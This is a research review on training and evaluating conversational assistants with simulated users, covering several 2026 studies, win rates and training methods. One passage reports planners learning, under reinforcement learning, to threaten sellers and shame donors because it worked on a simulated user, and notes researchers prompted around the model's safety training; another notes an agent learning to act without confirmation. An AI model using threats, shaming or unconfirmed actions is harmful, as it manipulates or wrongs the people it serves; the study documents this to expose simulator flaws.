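*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users get frustrated when human users would. Its dataset, from Google, contains 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. The researchers sent about a fifth of the tasks to a deliberately bad recommender without telling the participants. It misread keywords, focused on trivial details and searched a degraded catalogue. Participants reported more than twice as much frustration with it as with the good one (0.16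 against 0.06).

The researchers then tested three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. The first, a roleplayer, was told that real users are usually brief and that it should leave if it became too annoyed. The second received three similar human conversations as examples at each turn, and the third was fine-tuned on the dataset. The roleplayer stayed polite and patient with the bad recommender. The other two became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, even when their human examples came only from conversations with the good recommender. An LLM judge estimated the frustration, and the test covered only one kind of bad recommender.

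Meshi and colleagues also trained a detector that told simulated conversations from human ones with 99% accuracy. It gave all three simulators an average human-likeness score of 0.004 out of 1. A much simpler program that looked only at words and word pairs reached 92% accuracy. Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google article also called *ConvApparel*, mention flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking as signs of a simulator.

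A detector that distinguishes simulated users from human ones can succeed by using features that hardly matter for training, such as correct spelling. An assistant probably learns nothing harmful from a user who spells correctly. Differences in how patient users are and what they reveal are more worrying, because they change which of the assistant's replies lead to a good outcome.

The *ConvApparel* paper lists five faults that researchers have found in simulators: wordiness, an inconsistent persona, incoherent preferences, unrealistic knowledge and too much patience. Its own experiments mainly concern wordiness and patience. Training with the other faults could plausibly give an assistant bad habits too. If a simulated shopper asks for a cheap coat and later chooses an expensive one without comment, training rewards the assistant less for remembering the budget. A simulated shopper who already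 knows every fabric gives the assistant no practice at explaining fabrics. Meshi and Goldman warn that training for unrealistic simulators could harm performance with real users, but they leave measuring this to future work.

### When simulated ratings agree with people's

Simulators can also rate an assistant differently than people do. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill out the same survey as human customers, about the same conversations. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than the customers did on a three-level scale, where the largest possible difference is 2. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ones for task completion. Training an assistant on such ratings could reinforce a manner that people find robotic.

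τ-bench's automatic score didn't match people's judgments well either. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some disagreement is natural, because the check gives full marks for correctly refusing a request that breaks the policy. Customers may also miss errors in a database they can't see. But a filter that keeps only the passing conversations doesn't reliably select the ones that people found satisfactory.

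Reading a transcript is a poor way to learn how the user felt. When Meshi and colleagues compared an LLM judge's estimates of satisfaction with the shoppers' own reports, agreement was only 0.165 out of a possible 1. Other people who read the transcripts did no better, at 0.155. The judge and these readers agreed with each other much more, at 0.579. Developers often check an LLM judge against human annotators, and this result suggests that a judge can pass that check while misjudging how satisfied the user was.

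Dou and colleagues obtained much better agreement in SimulatorArena by averaging over many conversations. They compared ratings for 27 groups, each combining one assistant with one difficulty level or type of document. When the simulators had detailed user profiles, agreement was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents. When the same GPT-4o rater read the real conversations, agreement was 0.83 and 0.89. Replacing real users with simulators therefore reduced agreement only a little for tutoring, but more for documents.

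Simulated students wrote about 90 words per message without profiles and 24 with them, while real students wrote 16. For documents, a simple length limit brought messages close to the human average, but simulators given the full profile predicted people's ratings better, even though their messages were almost twice as long as people's.

The profiles came from the same human conversations that the simulators were supposed to reproduce, and a developer who wants to simulate new users won't have such conversations. In document writing, people rated most of the nine assistants similarly and two of them lower, so part of the simulators' agreement with people may come from recognising that those two were worse. Training needs finer distinctions, because it usually compares two replies from the same assistant. SimulatorArena shows that simulated users can help to rank assistants, but it doesn't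 test whether their ratings are accurate enough for these finer distinctions.

### Habits these differences could teach

So far, almost every link between a way simulated users differ from humans and a habit the assistant learns is an inference. The clearest exception comes from the assistant described earlier, whose simulated user did not challenge its "You mentioned" claims.

| Measured difference | Habit it could teach | Status |
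|---|---|---|
| Simulated students write 90 words per message, real ones 16 | Answering at once, without checking for missing details | Inferred |
| GPT-5-mini puts 43% of its words into its first two messages, people 32% | Asking too few questions | Inferred |
| GPT-4o almost never ends a conversation when a person would | Long replies and unnecessary extra turns | Inferred |
| GPT-4o gives up its goal in 29% of tests | Changing the subject when a request is difficult | Inferred |
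| Role-playing customers and shoppers tolerate mistakes | Making unsupported claims and leaving errors uncorrected | Seen in one simulated case |
| GPT-5.1 finds the agent more human-like than people do | Keeping a manner that people dislike | Inferred |

A simulated user that reveals everything at the start makes questions less useful, but one that keeps answering however many it is asked gives the assistant less reason to limit them. Whether the assistant learns to ask fewer questions or more depends on the task and the reward, so a developer can't predict it from a list of differences between simulated and human users. To find out, the developer has to compare assistants trained with different simulators by testing them with people, as Suh and colleagues did.

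### Which simulated role shapes the strategy

*Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined what systems learn, but only in simulation. It studied four dialogue planners, programs that choose the next move in a conversation (such as making a counteroffer) and leave the wording to a language model. The planners' tasks were haggling over a price, giving emotional support and persuading someone to donate to charity.

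Planners that used reinforcement learning came to rely on a few strategies. Huang and colleagues measured variety with entropy, which is zero if a planner always chooses the same strategy. In the charity task with GPT-4.1, asking the language model to choose a strategy gave an entropy of 2.08. A planner called PPDPP was trained on simulated conversations, and its entropy was 0.26. Two planners that search ahead during the conversation kept more variety, and in emotional support they were sometimes less biased than the untrained model.

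To find the source of the bias, the researchers assigned GPT-4.1, a Llama model and a Qwen model to three roles: the system, the simulated user and the critic that scores the outcome. Three models in three roles make 27 combinations for each planner, or 324 experiments over all planners and tasks. They compared the resulting mixes of strategies $P$ and $Q$ with

$$\text{convergence} = 1 - \tfrac12\big[\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)\big], \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

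where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Identical mixes score 1. If one planner makes counteroffers 90% of the time and threats 10%, and another does the reverse, they score about 0.47 (with logarithms to base 2).

In haggling, changing the model behind the simulated seller gave scores of 0.2 to 0.4, while changing only the system or the critic gave 0.6 to 0.8. In emotional support, changing the simulated user lowered the scores to between 0.1 and 0.3. The choice of simulated user therefore had the largest effect on which strategies the planner favoured. These results don't establish which simulated user, if any, led to the right mix of strategies, because the experiment had no human users and a good negotiator needn't use every strategy equally often.

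Developers often try to reduce such dependence by giving simulated users varied personas. Huang and colleagues varied personality types and decision-making styles, and report that this often made the bias worse. The rise in bias scores wasn't statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that personas didn't help.

The researchers also added inappropriate strategies to the planners' options, including threats in haggling and shaming in the charity task. Over ten rounds of training with GPT-4.1, the planners chose these strategies more and more, often with higher success rates in simulation. In one conversation about a sofa and loveseat, the buyer criticised the style, warned that the seller might end up paying movers, and threatened to walk away. The simulated seller, who had earlier offered $550, accepted $420. The researchers had written prompts to get around the model's safety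 training. The planners learned that threats work on a seller played by GPT-4.1, but the study didn't test whether they would work on people.

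## Testing with people which simulator trains the better assistant

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues reported a study in which human users tested assistants trained with different simulators. The researchers changed only the simulator and kept the initial assistant, the LLM judges, the scoring instructions and the learning algorithm the same.

### Four simulated users

All four simulators run on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model with 14 billion parameters. The basic role-player gets a short summary of the goal, along with instructions adapted from CollabLLM's. It writes every user message, including the first. Suh and colleagues describe this design as the most common, since it needs no human data.

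The second simulator is the same role-player, except that the first message is one a person typed in WildChat. The third also starts from real first messages, but its guidelines vary, so it may play someone in a hurry, someone who mistypes about one word in five, someone who asks side questions the assistant can't answer, or the standard user. All the conversations in a GRPO group get the same persona. Otherwise an attempt with the hurried user would tend to score below one with the standard user, and training would suppress replies that had nothing wrong with them.

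The fourth is a simulator fine-tuned with the UserLM recipe on the user's side of 268,636 WildChat conversations, which also taught it when to end a conversation. It too starts from real opening messages.

The assistant is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 3 billion parameters. Two LLM judges score each conversation for how well the assistant met the goal, how useful it was and how clearly it wrote. They are not told to penalize length or to reward the assistant for asking questions. One training run takes about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight GPUs.

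### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose something to write, such as a blog post about learning a language as an adult, and answered a few preparatory questions about it. They then wrote to two unnamed assistants at once, saw the replies side by side, picked one and explained why. The conversation continued from the chosen reply for at least five turns. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants, which gave at least 450 choices per pair, with a tie counted as half a win.

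| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with basic role-player vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the basic role-player made no difference that people reliably noticed. They did reliably notice a difference after training with the fine-tuned simulator, but it was modest, and they preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one in 58% of comparisons.

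The three results are consistent. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of $p$ corresponds to a score gap of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The assistant trained with the basic role-player scores 0.02 above the untrained one, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scores 0.29 above that. These gaps predict that the fine-tuned simulator's assistant would beat the untrained one 57.9% of the time, very close to the measured 58.1%. Different participants judged each pair, so this is a real test of consistency, but the intervals are so wide that such a close match is partly luck.

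Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal, natural and aware of the context. It lost comparisons when they wanted something short or in a strict format, and one participant objected to its headings, "First Paragraph, Second Paragraph". They liked the assistant trained with the role-player for its complete, tidy drafts, but often found that it was stiff and used too many bullet points.

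However, the basic role-player makes up its opening message, while the fine-tuned simulator starts from a real one, so the 57.3% in the human study doesn't show how much of the lead comes from realistic follow-ups. Participants didn't try the assistants trained with the other two role-players, which would have helped to separate the effect of the follow-ups from that of the opening message.

The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. They allow for a different sample of participants, but Suh and colleagues trained only one 3-billion-parameter assistant with each simulator, and reinforcement learning can turn out differently from one run to the next. An older study of restaurant-finding systems, *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018), was more careful about this. For each of two simulators, the researchers picked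 two of five trained systems, and they tested all four picks with people in 1,000 dialogues.

### One reply to a real conversation

WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real conversations held out from WildChat, tests the assistant trained with each of the four simulators. The assistant reads a conversation up to the person's last message and writes one reply. Three LLM judges, different from those used in training, vote on each item of a checklist written for that conversation. The checklists average 11.4 items.

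| Training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The win rates have margins of error of just under 3 points. Unlike the human study, these results let us separate the effects of real openings, personas and the simulator model. The fine-tuned simulator's assistant satisfies 7.9 percentage points more of the checklist than the basic role-player's. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points, personas add 1.1, which is within the margin of error, and the remaining 3.8 come from replacing the role-player with a model trained on human data. When Suh and colleagues repeated the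 training with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant, the results fell in the same order, from 33.5% without training to 42.9% with the fine-tuned simulator, which makes it less likely that the order came from a lucky run.

The method in the last row of the table uses no simulated user. The assistant reads part of a recorded conversation and writes one reply, which the same judges score. On WildBench, this method beat all three role-players and tied with the fine-tuned simulator, at 49.3% in a direct comparison. WildBench suits this method because the test has the same form as the training. Still, a developer with the recordings needed to fine-tune a simulator could have got the same WildBench score without simulating anybody. The fine-tuned simulator's assistant did better in complete simulated conversations, but only by about 1 to 2 points out of 100. The human study didn't include the assistant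 trained on recordings.

The choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended tasks. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied more of the checklist than the one trained with the basic role-player, by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success there depends mainly on whether the assistant can solve the problem, which these conversations don't teach. Consistent with this, the fine-tuned simulator's assistant improved on the untrained assistant most in neutrality, specific detail and clarity, and not significantly in numerical accuracy or correct code. The human study used only writing tasks, so its 58.1% probably overstates how much the same training would help someone fix a bug.

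### Larger simulators

Suh and colleagues conclude that a larger role-player doesn't train a better assistant. Naous and colleagues had already argued that better assistants make worse simulated users, but they didn't train assistants with them. Suh and colleagues did, replacing the model behind the third role-player with the newer Qwen3 in two sizes. The checklist score was 57.5% with 14 billion parameters and 59.2% with 32 billion, compared with 57.7% for the original. With fine-tuned simulators, the score rose with size, from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion.

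That contrast is less clear than the paper suggests. Within the Qwen3 family, the assistant trained with the larger role-player beat the one trained with the smaller in 53.3% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, which just excludes a tie. With fine-tuned simulators, the same increase in size gave a win rate of 56.8%. The two win rates differ by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 3.9. So size helped the fine-tuned simulators and may have helped the role-players a little. Developers will probably find it more useful to know that the smallest fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as the largest role-player.

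### Swapping the simulated user at test time

In a cross-simulator test, the assistant talks to a simulated user other than the one it trained with. Suh and colleagues tested every assistant with every simulator, and with a second fine-tuned simulator that none of the assistants had trained with. Each column shows one assistant's scores, which range from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Basic role-player | Real openings | Real openings and personas | Fine-tuned simulator |
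|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player with real openings and personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because a cooperative user raises every assistant's score. A developer who tests with the basic role-player sees only the first row. There, training with the role-player raised the score by 20 points, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored just 0.2 points higher than the role-player's. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the two assistants are 9.6 points apart. People also preferred the fine-tuned simulator's assistant, so testing with the basic role-player alone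 misses a difference that mattered to them.

A rough way to see why is to split the score of an assistant $\pi$ into three parts:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = q(\pi) + e_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + e_{\text{judge}}(\pi)$$

$q$ is how good the assistant is for people, $e_{\text{sim}}$ is the part of its score that comes from the simulated user's oddities, and $e_{\text{judge}}$ is the part that comes from the judges' preferences. Training raises the sum through whichever term is easiest to raise, so a high score with the training simulator is weak evidence about $q$. Changing the simulator removes much of $e_{\text{sim}}$, unless the new one has the same oddities, but leaves $e_{\text{judge}}$ unchanged.

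This may explain an odd result. Suh and colleagues write that assistants trained with role-players fail to generalise, but the assistant trained with the basic role-player is still 12 points ahead of the untrained one when the fine-tuned simulator plays the user. It kept 60% of its gain, yet people saw no improvement. The same two models supplied the training reward and judged these tests, so some of those 12 points may reflect how those models score responses. Cross-simulator testing picked the better of the two trained assistants, but it did not show whether the worse one had improved at all.

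The second fine-tuned simulator was trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, and shares no training conversations with the first. The assistant trained with the first simulator still leads by 6 points when tested with the second, so its advantage doesn't depend on being tested with the simulator it trained with. But both simulators were built with the same method from conversations on the same website, so this test wouldn't reveal a fault they share.

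Shi and colleagues found that restaurant-booking systems that scored well in simulation did not always do well with people, and this problem persists with stronger models. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82–84% of τ-bench conversations when leading chat models played the customer, compared with 63.6% with people. Some of that gap may be an artefact. Zhou and colleagues reported the same 63.6% for an agent running on the older GPT-5.2, so the figure for people may come from that weaker agent.

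### A gap that grows with each turn

Suh and colleagues also measured how the difference between two assistants changes with the length of the conversation. They compared the fine-tuned simulator's assistant with the one trained on real openings and a role-player:

$$\Delta_t(u) = \bar r_t(\pi_{\text{fine-tuned}}, u) - \bar r_t(\pi_{\text{role-player}}, u)$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average score of conversations that last $t$ turns with simulated user $u$. The difference is about the same at every length when the role-player is the user. When the fine-tuned simulator is the user, both assistants score lower in longer conversations, but the score of the role-player's assistant falls faster, so the difference grows.

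The proposed reason is that the assistant is more likely to meet an unfamiliar situation as the conversation continues. Both assistants trained on real openings, so they start out about equally well prepared. Suppose each realistic follow-up then has a 10% chance of leading to a situation the assistant never practised, and the assistant doesn't recover. After one follow-up, 10% of conversations have gone off course, and after four, $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, have.

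However, the length of a conversation depends partly on how it went. A simulated user who gets what it wants may leave early, so the longer conversations contain more of the difficult requests, which may differ between the two assistants. Comparing the assistants at equal conversation length could therefore exaggerate the growth or hide some of it.

With people, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to win more often in later turns, though the intervals for single turns are wide. The study may well have understated this effect, because each conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred. An assistant that had gone off course therefore continued from its rival's reply instead of its own.

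### Why CollabLLM's role-player seemed to work

Wu and colleagues also trained an assistant with a role-player, and people liked the assistant. Suh and colleagues used nearly the same role-playing instructions and the same three kinds of writing task but found no benefit. The two studies differed in many other ways.

| | Wu and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters |
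| Simulated user | GPT-4o-mini, given the finished document | Qwen2.5-14B, given a short goal |
| Reward | Match with the document, fewer tokens, interactivity | Helpfulness, scored by two judges |
| Training data | Document writing, at first with GPT-4o's replies | General chat, with the assistant's own replies |
| Compared with | Untrained model, with and without instructions to ask | Untrained model and another trained assistant |
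| People's ratings | One assistant each, scores from 1 to 10 | Two side by side, a choice at every turn |

Several of these could explain the result. A reward for matching the finished document limits the damage that a too easily pleased simulated user can do. CollabLLM may also have picked up some of GPT-4o's habits in the first stage of training, whichever model played the user. In simulated tests on documents, versions trained with rewards calculated without simulating later turns did worse than CollabLLM. This is evidence against the explanation based on GPT-4o's habits, but participants in the human study didn't try those versions.

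The rating method may matter as much as the training. A participant who sees a finished draft next to a question about the intended audience will often choose the draft, for the same reason that annotators do. CollabLLM's participants rated the document at the end, when their answers to the assistant's questions could already have improved it. The choice of method could therefore determine whether an assistant that asks good questions wins.

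The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. In the CollabLLM study, 56.9% of participants who used CollabLLM rated their document 9 or 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. These figures can be converted to a win rate by pairing a random participant from each group, counting a win when only one of them gave a 9 or 10, and scoring ties as half. CollabLLM's win rate is then 58.8%, almost the same as the fine-tuned simulator's 58.1%. But this estimate rests on few people. If the 201 participants were split evenly between the three assistants, its margin of error is about 8 points, which gives an interval of roughly 50% to 67%. The 8.2-point gap between 58.8% and the basic role-player's 50.6% has a margin of about 9 points, so chance alone could produce it.

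This conversion uses a single cut-off and ignores the time that CollabLLM saved, so it doesn't show that the results are the same. Neither study shows which of the differences matters. To find out, somebody would have to train an assistant with CollabLLM's reward and a fine-tuned simulator, and have people rate it by both methods.

### Narrow practice, or something else

Suh and colleagues attribute their result to the range of situations the assistant meets in training. A role-player reacts in much the same way each time, so the assistant practises in a small part of the possible conversations and does poorly in the rest. The cross-simulator scores and the growing gap both fit this explanation.

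Variety can't be the whole explanation, though. The personas were meant to make the role-player more varied, but they added only about 1 point on WildBench and 2 points in tests with the fine-tuned simulators. Typing errors and impatience may be the wrong kind of variety, since an assistant can learn to cope with a user who types "teh" and still have no practice with one who changes the plot of a story halfway through.

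The fine-tuned simulator's assistant may also have scored well on WildBench because it trained with users who resemble those in the test. The simulator learned from WildChat, and WildBench consists of WildChat conversations. Training on recordings, with no simulator, also succeeded, which supports this explanation because both methods use messages based on what people really wrote. The human study is the best answer to this objection, because its participants came from Prolific and chose from a prepared list of writing topics.

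Ending conversations at the right time could also matter. The role-players almost never ended a conversation, so their assistants trained on turns past the point where a real person would have stopped. Suh and colleagues compared the simulators' messages with people's on nine measures. The simulators' ranking on ending at the right time roughly matched the ranking of the assistants they trained. So did their rankings on the distribution of message lengths and closeness in meaning, but not those on word length and capitalisation. There were too few simulators to tell which of these matters, if any.

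The reward itself may also work less well with an easy user. GRPO divides by the spread of the scores in each group, so it enlarges small differences when all the conversations go well. Suppose four of five conversations score 9 and the fifth scores 8.5, because one of the two judges gave it an 8. The first four each get an advantage of 0.5, and the fifth gets −2. An arbitrary one-point difference from one judge then has as much influence as a real failure would have in a more varied group. The basic role-player's assistant reached an average of 88.5 out of 100, so groups like this may have been common late in training. This is a conjecture, but a developer could check it from the training logs.

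Other groups have since reported the same ranking. Phan and colleagues trained agents in eight simulated environments, once with GPT-5.5 as the user and once with a 9-billion-parameter simulator trained on human conversations. The agent trained with the smaller simulator did better with all nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with, although GPT-5.5 is by far the more capable model. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* also reports that fine-tuned simulators train better assistants than role-players do. Neither result replaces a comparison by people. The 9-billion-parameter simulator was also trained with reinforcement learning, so its advantage may not come from the human data alone.

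How far the human result extends is uncertain, because people tried only the 3-billion-parameter assistant, in English, on three kinds of writing. A much larger assistant may already handle most of what the fine-tuned simulator taught this one, which would shrink the gain. Or it may learn faster to do whatever wins a role-player's approval, which would make the choice of simulator matter more.

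## Training with users who leave information out

Customers often leave out something an agent needs, such as an order number or the answer to half of a two-part question. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that tested two small models, found that practising with such customers did not reliably make the models better at serving them.

### Sentences that never arrive

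In one design, the simulated customer writes a complete reply, and a program then replaces each sentence with "[inaudible]" with probability 0, 0.2 or 0.4. In one example, the customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and requests a refund to the original card. The agent receives the first and last sentences with "[inaudible]" between them, so it has to ask for the number or look it up through the customer's account. The simulated customer still has its complete messages and no sign that anything is missing, so it has no reason to repeat the number unless the agent asks.

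Masking changes only the text that reaches the agent. The task, the customer's knowledge and the reward stay the same, and the researchers can compare what the customer wrote with what the agent received. Instructing the simulator to be vague might also change what the customer wants, how patient it is and what it remembers. If the agent then failed more often, nobody could tell which change was responsible.

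Using a weaker model as the customer has the same drawback as vague instructions. Bao and colleagues tried it with OpenAI's open 20- and 120-billion-parameter models. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, that pattern had disappeared and all the differences were within the noise.

Masking is less realistic in that the agent can see from the marker that something is missing and where. A person who forgets to mention a constraint gives no sign of the omission.

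### What practice with masked customers changed

The agents were Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 2 billion parameters. Bao and colleagues trained them with GRPO on the shop tasks of τ²-bench and on ToolWOZ, a set of tasks about booking restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. They then tested each agent at every masking rate. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter agents, in percent:

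| Trained with | τ²-bench, clear | τ²-bench, 0.2 | τ²-bench, 0.4 | ToolWOZ, clear | ToolWOZ, 0.2 | ToolWOZ, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Clear customers | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| Masking at 0.2 | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| Masking at 0.4 | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |

On τ²-bench, the two agents trained with masked customers score 7 to 9 points lower than the agent trained with clear customers when tested with clear customers, and no higher when tested with heavily masked ones. At the highest masking rate, they lose 4.9 and 7.8 points, while the agent trained with clear customers loses 12.7. Their drops are smaller because they start from lower scores, so the smaller drops don't show that they are more robust.

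On ToolWOZ, training with masked customers did little harm. The agent trained at a masking rate of 0.2 leads by 2.5 points at the highest masking rate, but that lead is too small to mean much, because three training runs of the smaller model with the same setup had success rates of 69.1%, 71.8% and 75.2%.

The smaller model's results are less clear. On ToolWOZ, the agent trained at a masking rate of 0.2 beat the one trained with clear customers by almost 6 points when both were tested at that rate. That is more than the choice of test tasks would explain, but it is within the 6.1-point spread between those three runs. On τ²-bench, the agent trained at 0.4 was 5.6 points ahead with heavily masked customers and 4.2 points ahead with clear ones. Those scores are also unstable. One test of the agent trained with clear customers gave 46.1%, and two repeats gave 37.3% each.

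Training settings can matter more than masking. The 2-billion-parameter agent trained on ToolWOZ at 0.4 first scored 62.1% with heavily masked customers. Three later runs, with somewhat different settings and a checkpoint chosen on separate tasks, averaged 72.0%. The agent trained with clear customers scored 63.7%, but the researchers didn't retrain it in the same way. When they trained both kinds of agent alike, after a short round of fine-tuning, the agents trained with clear customers did better, at about 67% against 62.5%. So the experiments give no good evidence that masked practice helps, although they could easily have missed a benefit of three or four points.

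Mixing clear and masked customers in training didn't clearly help either. One schedule rotated the three masking rates, and another raised the rate gradually from 0 to 0.4. On ToolWOZ, the larger model trained with clear customers scored 10.9 points lower when customers were heavily masked. Training on the rotating schedule recovered 3.2 of those points, or 29%, and training on the gradual one recovered 7%. On τ²-bench, the rotating schedule recovered 15% of the loss and the gradual one 8%. All of these gains are within the noise. For the smaller model on ToolWOZ, both schedules lowered success with clear customers by 9 to 11 points.

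The program uses a fixed formula based on the task, the turn and the sentence's position to decide which sentences to remove, so at a given masking rate, an agent that repeats a task finds the same gaps each time. This may have limited what the agents could learn. New random gaps would have given them more varied practice, but the study doesn't compare the two methods.

### Five times as many questions

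Telling an agent to ask for missing information may not make it more successful. On ToolWOZ, Bao and colleagues added an instruction that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that the agent should ask the customer to repeat it before acting. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked message. At the highest masking rate, its success rose by 1.9 points without training and fell by 1.2 points after training with clear customers, but both changes were within the noise.

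To measure how much asking a question helps, the researchers continued conversations in several ways from 150 places where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed. Restoring the lost text raised the average reward by 11.0 points, while a single request to repeat raised it by 4.5. Asking after every masked message raised it by 1.3, and telling the agent which booking details were missing raised it by 1.5.

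The researchers later found that 39 of the 150 cases had lost no required booking details and that six more were partly mislabelled. In the remaining 105, asking the user once recovered only 3.0 of the 11.8 points that restoring the lost text would gain. The gain may be this small because the user's repeated answer can also lose sentences, and because each question uses one of the agent's 16 turns.

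On τ²-bench, the agent trained with heavily masked customers already asked for most of what it needed. When masking removed an order number, address or similar detail, it asked in 76% of cases, and 94% of those gaps closed. A gap remained in only 2.8% of conversations. Bao and colleagues estimate that such details account for about one of the 12.7 points lost. That estimate is rough because the 12.7-point loss was measured on the agent trained with clear customers, which may ask less often.

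Training with clear customers also made the agent more likely to act without confirmation. The shop's database check doesn't penalize skipping confirmation when the customer would have agreed. When masking removed a customer's "yes", the untrained 4-billion-parameter agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18%. After training, it went ahead 78% of the time. If the missing reply had been "no, wait", an agent that went ahead would change the wrong order.

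Rewarding questions directly didn't work either. The researchers gave one agent a small bonus for any attempt to recover missing information, and another agent a bonus only when the attempt succeeded. Neither did better on new tasks. More than a third of the first agent's bonuses went to routine questions after the customer's opening message. The bonus also seldom distinguished one attempt at a task from another, so it changed the training signal in only 6.6% of GRPO groups for the first agent and 1.9% for the second.

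### Comparing turns from the same situation

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage, whether the agent asks for a missing date or repeats a failed search. Bao and colleagues designed STAGPO (state-grouped policy optimization) to fix this.

Before each action, the agent writes a short note that the customer can't see. It lists what the task needs, what is missing and what the agent has just tried. A fixed rule reduces the note to a key. For ToolWOZ, the key contains the kind of booking, the next action, which details the agent knows and how its last tool call ended. It leaves out the details' values, so two conversations can match even if they record different party sizes. The method runs eight attempts at each task and groups turns with the same key if they come from at least three attempts. A turn in such a group gets the advantage

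$$A_{i,t} = A_i + \text{clip}\left(\frac{G_{i,t} - \bar G}{\sigma},\, -3,\, 3\right), \qquad G_{i,t} = 0.95^{\,T_i - t} R_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage of attempt $i$, $R_i$ is its reward, and $T_i$ is its number of turns. $G_{i,t}$ is the reward reduced by 5% for every turn remaining at turn $t$. $\bar G$ is the average of $G$ over the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards over the eight attempts, and the clip function limits the added term to between −3 and 3. Turns outside any group keep $A_i$.

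Suppose that four of the eight attempts to book a restaurant succeed, so that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the GRPO advantages are 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. In three attempts, the agent reaches a point where it has found restaurants and knows the area, cuisine and party size, but not the day. In two of them, it asks for the day and finishes three and five turns later. In the third, it tries to book without the day and fails.

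| What the agent does | $G$ | GRPO advantage | Added by STAGPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks, finishes three turns later | 0.86 | 1 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| Asks, finishes five turns later | 0.77 | 1 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| Books without the day | 0 | −1 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

Training now discourages the premature booking about twice as strongly as an ungrouped turn in the same failed conversation. This works even if the notes are inaccurate, as long as the agent writes them the same way in the same situation. This helps because rewarding the agent for accurate notes lowered its training reward in an earlier experiment.

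The following success rates come from agents trained and tested at the highest masking rate. The "warm-up" is brief fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own training conversations.

| Model and tasks | GRPO, no warm-up | GRPO after warm-up | STAGPO after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, ToolWOZ | 72.0 | 62.5 | 76.8 |
| 4 billion parameters, ToolWOZ | 74.8 | 77.2 | 81.5 |
| 2 billion parameters, τ²-bench | 24.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
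| 4 billion parameters, τ²-bench | 39.2 | 37.5 | 42.7 |

The evidence is strongest for the smaller model on ToolWOZ, where the researchers trained three agents with each method. All three STAGPO agents beat all three GRPO agents trained without the warm-up, though the closest pair is half a point apart. The average lead of 4.8 points is about 2.6 standard errors, which isn't conclusive with so few runs. STAGPO's lead over GRPO with the same warm-up is 14.3 points. GRPO did no better when the agent wrote the notes but training didn't group turns by them (60.1%), so the grouping made the difference. STAGPO also needs the warm-up, because without it STAGPO scored 67.1%, lower than GRPO without the warm-up.

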